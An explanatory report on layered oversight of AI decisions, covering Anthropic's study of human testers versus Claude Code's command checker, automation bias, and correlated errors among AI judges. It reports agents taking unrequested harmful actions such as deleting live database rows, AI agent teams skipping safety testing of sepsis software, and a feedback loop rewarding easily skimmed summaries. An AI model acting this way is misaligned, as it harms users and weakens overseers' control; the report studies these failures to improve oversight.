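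The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's checker, which clears or blocks commands without asking the user, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more requests. The checker's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

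In the benefits example, experts with a catch rate of 5% would find slightly fewer errors among the flagged claims than alert experts would by reviewing claims at random. But a benefits review takes six minutes, while a permission request often takes seconds, so benefits reviewers may not show the same decline.

Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approve requests without reading them get through more requests, so they may have made up a larger share of the late group.

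Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results while announcing that the checker would become the default. The testers had no stake in the code, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The results also leave out false alarms, and a checker that blocked everything would have caught 100%. The checker's false alarm rate of 0.4% in March suggests that blocking too much doesn't explain its results, though Anthropic has changed the checker since then.

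Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. However, careful users would also approve about that many if nearly every request were harmless, and people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with one substantial question than with dozens of small ones.

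Many users no longer answer minor permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so people who chose the checker may have been doing different tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so the checker would look better if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions among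 those that used it.

Inattentive approvals can do further damage if developers use them as training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training on those approvals leads models to produce more such summaries. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

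### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The testers were looking for one bad command among dozens of good ones. Psychologists who study visual search have known for two decades that people do this badly. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth and 30% when they appeared in a hundredth.

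Two habits seem to cause more misses when targets are rare. People stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they call something ambiguous a target. Both habits are usually sensible in that situation, but they are harmful if a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Experts show the effect in their everyday work too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Even with these added, only about 1% of the images the radiologists read showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 images in one sitting, with cancer in half the images, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

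The second reading took place in a laboratory, so the two conditions differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. If so, the gap is harder to explain without the low-prevalence effect.

If the effect applies to benefits claims, triage should also make experts better at noticing errors, because the checker raises the error rate among the claims they review from 1% to 17%. Suppose they catch 70% of errors at the lower rate and 85% at the higher one, roughly in line with the laboratory figures. Random review would then catch 3.5 errors a day and review of flagged claims would catch 68, or 19 times as many. The multiple was 16 under the earlier assumption that experts catch 90% of errors in both cases.

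Frequent false alarms would undo much of this. At a false alarm rate of 20%, only about 4% of the decisions the checker flagged would be actual errors. The experts wouldn't have time to review most of the flagged decisions, and they would be more likely to miss the errors among those they did review. Even an excellent checker has this problem if the first AI system rarely makes mistakes.

Making errors more common also tends to make reviewers raise more false alarms, because they expect to find something. In the mammography study, the radiologists wrongly called back 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, though this difference could be due to chance.

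Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on a chest X-ray dataset in which few images showed a collapsed lung. When each method deferred about 10% of the images, these included 38% to 48% of all the images that showed the condition. That should make the condition easier to notice.

But a very lopsided set of cases can cause a different kind of error. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into two types. When either type dominated, people became less accurate at identifying it, probably because they expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgement after giving the same answer many times. At the agency, where five in six decisions on flagged claims are right, this could lead experts to overturn correct ones.

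Telling people the true mix might prevent those doubts, but it doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew the share of cancerous cells before each block. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

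Taking a majority vote of seven students made the miss rate even higher. If each of three people independently catches an error with probability p, a majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A two-out-of-three vote catches more errors than a single reviewer only when each reviewer catches more than half of them. Three reviewers who each catch 45% of errors would catch 43% by majority vote. At the rate of Anthropic's testers, one reviewer would block 13.6% of dangerous commands and a majority of three would block about 5%, while a rule that let any one of the three block a command would stop about 35%. So the two-out-of-three vote described earlier for benefits claims beats a single reviewer only if the reviewers are still paying attention.

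### Whether seniority protects

Even experts can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence from medicine, including a 2023 mammography experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists assessments that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were wrong. When the advice was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment 19.8% of the time, those with moderate experience 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

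Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The experiment had no group that read without AI, so some of the gap may reflect skill at reading difficult images.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having the same people read each scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The readers were looking for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's blood vessels. In ten of the 20 scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. Alongside the mammography results, the table shows how often readers were certain there was no aneurysm at those places.

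| Reader's experience | Mammograms: right despite wrong advice | Aneurysm scans: certain there was none, without AI | Aneurysm scans: the same, with the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The false alarms had no overall effect on the most experienced readers. The least experienced readers recommended a follow-up scan in 21 of 30 readings instead of 9. But they also gained the most from the AI, finding every real aneurysm with it and only 69% without it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes the same pattern for collapsed lungs, where a correct alert helps junior doctors most and a wrong one can harm them most.

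For tiered review, this suggests that first-tier reviewers will often accept a checker's false alarms, and that experts can correct many of them. But each experience group had only three readers, so the result for the experts is far from certain. Even reviewers who recognize a false alarm may not overrule it. Two of the radiologists said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a finding they doubted.

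The aneurysm study didn't test what happens when the AI misses something, which may be the greater danger. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a study with 14 mammograms on which the AI had failed to mark the cancer. Radiologists reading without AI found 71% of these cancers, while those using it found 39%. Eye tracking showed that the group with AI searched slightly less. An unmarked image seems to reassure people, which is a reason to hide the checker's verdict from anyone who reviews the cases it cleared.

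Experts can also give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information, even though the two overlapped.

Senior readers in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* were willing to overrule AI. It flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional look, and they recalled only 55 of the patients, 11 of whom had cancer. They read about 90% of the flagged images at least as fast as a routine mammogram. The researchers take this as a sign that the readers assessed the flags critically. They may be right, but the low-prevalence effect would also make people dismiss flags quickly when so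 few of them are cancers, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from the dismissals alone.

### An AI that gets worse during the test

In most of these studies, the AI's reliability stayed the same. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI system deteriorates. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

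The researchers set the AI's advice to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy with AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people who had not yet seen its advice. So they rejected some of the bad advice, but the rest still lowered their accuracy.

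After the test, only six of the 48 mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their judgement. This is a common proposal for preventing automation bias because it makes people look at the evidence first. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that difference may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the proposal.

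The group's first answers didn't become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, so it was the revisions that made the final answers worse. Participants' confidence in their first answers did fall, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to question themselves when they disagreed with it. An organisation that asks for a first judgement could therefore keep it on record and send disagreements with the AI to someone else, instead of having the same person reconsider.

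Experience made no difference to the results, but this is a weak test of seniority because only 11 participants were experienced physicians, and they came from many specialties. In the aneurysm study, by contrast, the most experienced readers were specialists in brain imaging, reading the kind of scan they knew best. Skill at the exact task may protect people more than rank or years of service. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about software developers, who rely on AI too much when they work in an unfamiliar programming language.

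The AI's failure in the experiment was more drastic than most real ones, since its accuracy fell from 90% to zero in 40 cases. A slower decline would give people more time to notice it, but the signs would be fainter. Reviewers who work case by case also have trouble seeing a change in the error rate. Checking 20 of the AI's answers against known results would make the change easier to see, since a reviewer would expect about two errors at 90% accuracy and eight at 60%. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share responsibility for this kind of monitoring.

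### Losing the skill to decide unaided

Attention can recover after a rest, but a skill that reviewers rarely use may be harder to restore. They need that skill when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge their work by the detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. According to Sánchez, the detection rate was 28.4% before doctors began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards.

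That is a loss of about a fifth, which would be serious if AI caused it. But this observational study compared two periods and didn't assign AI to doctors at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the hospitals. Sánchez treats the result as a signal from one study, too weak to show how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, the same kind of AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use. A hospital could therefore gain overall even if its doctors lost some unaided skill. The loss matters more for oversight, because the person's job is to notice what the AI has missed.

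Mitchell and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research on reduced vigilance and critical thinking among people who use AI, and developers' complaints that supervising coding agents is dull. They report no new experiment, and much of the research they cite studied people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay. Checking someone else's decision may preserve more skill, especially if the reviewer works through the evidence first.

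They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their faults. People do adapt in some settings. For example, the fact-checking raters described earlier became more accurate with practice. But those raters judged sentences one at a time, which gave them far more practice at the underlying task than someone gets from approving an agent's requests.

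### Where the next experts come from

Triage can also keep people from becoming experts. In many organisations, experts start in the first tier. They learn what normal cases look like by handling hundreds of them, and the easy cases let them practise without much risk. AI triage removes these cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may never develop the basic skills they would need to take over when automation fails.

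Triage also reduces the number of trainees. In the earlier example, it cut the need for first-tier reviewers by two-thirds but left the need for experts unchanged. Suppose the agency has 20 experts, of whom 10% leave each year, and 30 first-tier reviewers, of whom one in 15 becomes an expert each year. Two experts leave each year and two replace them. If triage cuts the first tier to ten people and the promotion rate stays the same, the agency gains only one new expert every 18 months. After ten years it would have about 11 experts, although it would still need 20.

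An agency would see the savings in the first year and the shortage of experts much later. It could hire from elsewhere, but that won't work if every agency has made the same change. The shortage would also make it harder to deal with a growing backlog in the usual way, by hiring more reviewers.

These numbers are only an illustration, and the promotion rate might rise. A first-tier reviewer who handles 50 random claims a day sees an error about every other day. With 50 flagged claims, the reviewer sees about eight errors a day and might learn to recognise them much faster. Whether this makes up for seeing fewer ordinary claims probably depends on feedback, because a reviewer who wrongly approves a claim and never hears about it learns to treat similar claims as correct.

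Mitchell and colleagues base their argument mainly on reasoning about how people learn. They don't offer data on how many first-tier reviewers become experts with and without AI, and an agency would need several years of its own records to find out.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen remedies and recommend combining several. Some slow reviewers down or make them think before approving. Others reduce the number of approvals, monitor reviewers for signs of fatigue, or give them breaks, training and better incentives. Nobody has tested the recommended combination, and the evidence for the individual remedies is uneven.

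Planting cases with known errors has the most direct support. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among L shapes in a series of images, only 10% of which contained one. For every 250 of these images, the researchers mixed in 50 more that all contained a T, and showed students the answer after each added image. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, without more false alarms.

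The benefit depended on what the extra images contained. In another experiment, students searched for two letters, one of which appeared in 80% of the extra images. Their detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which may be due to chance. Seeded test cases that contain only invented job details may therefore do little to help reviewers notice a missing bank account.

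Older results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better at catching targets than having two people screen every case.

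Seeding also takes up reviewers' time. At the ratio in the letter experiment, an agency with 476 flagged claims a day would need 95 test cases, but its experts have time for only 24 more reviews. Fewer test cases can still measure reviewers' attention, even if they do little to improve it. The mammography researchers used 100 test cases over nine months to learn how many cancers the clinic missed.

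Feedback may achieve the same thing with fewer resources. In a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but raised it from 20% to 50% in the practice images, on which people received feedback. People then missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the real work. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and it let the researchers statistically correct the answers for people's tendency to underestimate rare events. Some of the researchers work for the company that runs the platform. An agency that already gives its reviewers practice cases could apply the feedback method by including more errors in those cases.

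Breaks and rotation make sense if attention falls over a session, but they reduce capacity. If experts rested for ten minutes in every hour, the agency's 50 hours would shrink to about 42. They could then do 417 reviews a day, too few for the 476 flags. Anthropic's study doesn't show whether a break would restore the testers' catch rate.

Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions could save time as well as attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then presenting all of its changes together. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code fits this idea, though a plan is easier to reject than finished work. Reviewers also have to see each batch before the agent does anything irreversible.

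Managers could watch for reviews that take less time while the approval rate stays the same, or for reviewers who stop asking for more information. These signs are ambiguous, because an experienced reviewer may be faster for good reasons and an improving AI deserves fewer objections. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start working towards the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that managers count objections can simply object more often.

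To protect reviewers' skills, Mitchell and colleagues propose that they regularly do the underlying task without AI. This follows from the colonoscopy result, but that study didn't test it. The agency could have trainees decide, without AI, some of the claims that the checker would otherwise clear, and have an expert correct their mistakes. Even 20 such claims a day, at six minutes of expert time each, would take two of the experts' 2.4 spare hours.

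## Why successive layers miss the same errors

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, usually more than 1% of errors get past both. Multiplying the rates to get 1% is right only if the misses are independent. They usually aren't, because the errors that reach the second check are the ones that were hard for the first to catch, and these are often hard for the second too.

The general formula adds a term for this:

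joint miss rate = m1 × m2 + r × √(m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2))

Here m1 and m2 are the miss rates of the two checks and r is the correlation between their misses. For two checks that each miss 10%, it gives:

| Correlation (r) | Errors that pass both checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

An organisation deciding whether to pay for another layer should look at the last column, because a check that catches 90% of all errors may catch a far smaller share of the errors that earlier layers missed.

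### People and a checker on the same commands

The study in which paid testers and Claude Code's checker judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands gives a rare view of how two checks overlap. Anthropic published how often each blocked a command that the other allowed, which is enough to reconstruct the full table:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
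| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human testers blocked only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed, compared with 13.6% of all dangerous commands. If their misses had been independent of the checker's, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Adding the testers as a second layer would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, and someone would have had to answer every request that the checker let through.

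The correlation in this table is only 0.09, but with miss rates of 86% and 11%, it can't exceed 0.14. It could reach 1 only if both checks had the same miss rate. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that two layers complement each other. The share of the first layer's misses that the second catches is easier to interpret.

The testers judged the commands separately and didn't review the checker's output, so they can't have relied on it. More likely, some commands looked less alarming than others to both people and the checker. Alert experts might have added more than these testers, who caught little.

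### Errors that leave no trace in the file

The simplest cause of shared misses is that both layers see the same incomplete information. Suppose 100 benefit decisions are wrong, and in eight of them the applicant has a job that the file doesn't mention. A checker that reads the file misses all eight, plus about two of the other 92 through random slips, for a miss rate of 10%.

A second checker of the same quality, reading the same file, will probably catch the two slips but can't catch the other eight, so the joint miss rate is about 8% instead of 1%. Adding more such checkers wouldn't lower it further.

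### AI systems that make the same mistakes

Even when the evidence is in the file, two AI systems may misread it in the same way. Two large studies from 2025 measured how similar language models' mistakes are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from the problem that accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The researchers' measure, CAPA, counts only the agreement beyond chance:

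similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score of one means complete agreement. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

Nine models judged other models' answers to difficult exam questions without a reference solution. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this is legitimate, since a model that resembles a good judge is probably good itself. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave 71% to a smaller model from its own family and 67% to a more accurate Llama model.

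Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. A checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the first system's can flag an error when the two give different wrong answers, but it misses the error when they give the same one.

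These studies used exam questions and older models. Follow-ups from 2026 tested AI judges more directly, but their results differ on how bad the problem is.

The gloomier result comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges who would carry the same information:

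effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges of this kind would never raise that figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable interpretations. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on a separate test with fixed answers, so ambiguity does not fully explain the shared errors.

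Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found much less overlap. Their judges decided whether a research report or a coding agent's work met a specific written requirement. Errors by three leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped by an average of 16% for research and 21% for coding. If overlap means the fraction of all errors made by either of two judges that both made, independent judges with similar error rates would overlap by about 4% and 7%. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.2.

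Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous requirements, which probably lowered the figure. Their judges were also much stronger than Kohli's, so the result doesn't fit the idea that better models always make more similar mistakes.

The benefits agency's checker misses 20 of 100 wrong decisions. If a second checker had the same miss rate and its misses were independent of the first's, both would miss four of the 100. They would both miss about seven if their misses had a correlation of 0.2, and about ten at 0.39.

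Using a different type of AI for the next layer may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised judging models from two vendors and found that the two types' errors were correlated, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. The paper suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training and unwritten conventions, but its data can't show which of them are responsible.

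An organisation can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that models have in common. If two models each accept both a claim and its opposite, they share at least one error. The count gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses false beliefs that the models hold consistently.

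### Layers that rely on each other

Reviewers can also miss the same errors because each does less when someone else is checking. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put in less effort as part of a team, and diffusion of responsibility when nobody acts because each person could leave it to someone else.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time. Each checked fewer of the system's decisions than a person working alone, and the pair's combined total was not clearly higher than one person's.

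A second person may also trust the same machine as the first. In a flight simulation that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.2. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unannounced events, probably because a wrong instruction at least gives a trained person something to question.

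People who work after a machine may not notice that they are less careful. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. About half worked alone, and the others believed that a robot had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

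Both groups spent about the same time on each board and looked at about the same area. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at defects without noticing them. With five defects and 42 people, the evidence is modest, but it suggests that managers can't reliably judge the quality of a review by how long it takes.

The second layer was still useful. The robot missed 5.2% of the defects in the experiment. A person who finds two-thirds of those reduces the joint miss rate to 1.8%, though a person who searched as carefully as someone working alone would have reduced it to 0.8%.

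Could an extra layer make things worse than no layer at all? Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that it could, in response to calls for more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He described three ways this might happen:

- Common-mode error: the addition brings a new way for the whole system to fail, as when one of the extra guards helps the attackers.
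- Social shirking: each guard does less because others are on duty.
- Overcompensation: people feel safer and take more risk.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs.

Adding a second check could lead an organisation to overcompensate by automating more decisions. If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.3, the second check cuts the share of errors that get through from 10% to 3.7%. But if this reassures the organisation enough to triple the number of decisions it automates, and the AI makes errors at the same rate, slightly more errors get through than before.

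### AI teams that check less

Diffusion of responsibility also seems to occur among AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No solution could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how to balance them.

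In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model. The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. With two less capable models, it was only about one and five points lower.

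An AI model then read the transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem once they knew about it. In a statistical analysis across all five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent had a sensible reason to stick to its own module, but that left no agent responsible for the safety of the assembled software.

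The gap was smaller on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. It ranged from 3 to 17 points, with Mythos Preview showing the smallest gap, and the three behaviours explained less of it. All the models came from Anthropic, so other developers' agents may behave differently.

The study matters for layered oversight because the researchers tried having coders review one another, giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, and making the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

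### How well the proposed remedies work

Taking the second checker from a different model family, as is usually advised, seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

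Peng and colleagues found that models differed in how they checked coding work. GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the Google and Anthropic models were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. Pairing a strict checker with a permissive one could be useful, though an organisation would have to test this on its own cases. It should choose the second checker by how many of the first one's misses it catches. At Kohli's correlation, a second checker with an 80% catch rate would catch about half of the errors that an equally good first checker missed. A checker that caught only 60% of errors would be a better addition if its misses were unrelated to the first one's, because it would still catch about 60% of the errors the first one missed.

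Asking the same model again helps even less. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came within three to five repeated votes, because repetition removes random slips but not mistakes the model makes every time. Having the judges reason step by step didn't help Kohli's panel either, and raised the correlation to 0.46.

Giving each layer different evidence helps catch errors that rereading cannot find. In the example with eight undeclared jobs, a second reading of the file reduces the misses from ten to eight. Searching payroll records instead would reduce them to six, even if the search found only half of the undeclared jobs and no other errors. The example is hypothetical, but some evidence points the same way. In Google's test of supervised medical consultations, physicians had the full transcript as well as the AI's note, and they seem to have consistently corrected invented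 details.

Getting different evidence costs money, and the second source may have its own gaps, as payroll records do for cash work. The agency would still do better to ask what evidence the first layer lacks than which model is most accurate.

Blind second review, in which the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's verdict, has direct experimental support. Cymek had people search simulated mammograms for target letters, which were rare and hidden in visual noise. People working alone found 40% of them. Pairs who worked blind found 71%, close to the 73% expected from their individual catch rates if their misses were independent. Knowing that someone else would also check didn't make them search less. The pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms as people working alone.

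In a second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. These inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. However, in the final part of the experiment, where the marks stopped, teams still found 67% of the targets, compared with 70% for the blind teams. The advantage of blinding was therefore small here, but it may be larger in a busy office. Cymek cites earlier work in which people had other tasks at the same time, and those who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less and found fewer defects.

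Hiding one layer's verdict from the next can keep the second reviewer from relying on it, but doesn't make a hard error easier to see. Anthropic's testers were blind to the checker's verdict and still caught only 5% of the errors it missed. Blind reviewers also lose any time the first reviewer's notes would have saved them.

The best support for a single named owner comes from Srinivasan and colleagues. In some teams, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and let that coder change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over ordinary teams, slightly more than the 24 points gained by using a single agent, though the effect varied by model. The most reliable arrangement, in which the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone at the start, raised the share by 32 points. The specification seems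 to have made teams more cautious, though they didn't test more. More cautious software also treats more patients who don't have sepsis.

One agent seems to need both the duty to test the finished product and the power to change it. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system did not close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

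Nobody has shown that the same arrangement works as well in a human organisation, where an owner can be overworked or ignored. At the benefits agency, the owner would need the time to send invented claims through every stage from the AI's decision to the payment, and the authority to change any stage that let an error through.

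## Checking the cases that were never flagged

Of the benefits agency's 10,000 daily decisions, 9,524 take effect without a person seeing them. In the running example, 20 of these (0.21%) are wrong. The experts' results could look almost the same if 220 were wrong, because nobody opens these files.

Complaints reveal only some of the errors in unflagged cases. An applicant whom the agency wrongly refuses may appeal, but one who receives too much money has little reason to report it.

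### How a blind spot lasts

Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person, so it has no outcomes for people kept in jail. The agency's checker has the judge's role because its flags determine which decisions an expert labels right or wrong.

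The problem gets worse if the agency retrains the checker on those labels. Suppose 10 of the 20 errors missed each day occur because the AI misreads the accounts of self-employed applicants, and the checker clears all of these claims. The reviewed cases contain no examples of this mistake, so retraining can't teach the checker to flag it. If developers also label every cleared claim "right", a year of 250 working days adds 2,500 of these errors to the training data as correct decisions. The retrained checker may still raise fewer false alarms, which would improve the figures the agency tracks.

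Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved the problem by using differences between judges. If similar cases go to strict and lenient judges, the lenient judges' cases show what happens to some of the people a strict judge would have jailed. An agency could create such differences by lowering the checker's threshold for a random tenth of claims. Reviewing the extra flagged claims would reveal errors just below the usual threshold. Finding errors that the checker clears with high confidence would still require a random sample of all cleared claims.

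### How to draw an audit sample

An audit of cleared cases has six steps:

1. List every decision that took effect without review, including any that fixed rules let through before the checker saw them.
2. Use a random number generator to choose from the list. If staff choose, they will tend to skip the kinds of case that nobody suspects.
3. Put the chosen claims in the experts' ordinary queue without the checker's verdict, because experts may relax if they know that the checker cleared a claim.
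4. Review each claim as carefully as a flagged one, ideally with evidence that the AI didn't have, such as payroll records.
5. Correct the errors, calculate the error rate and work out how high the true rate could plausibly be.
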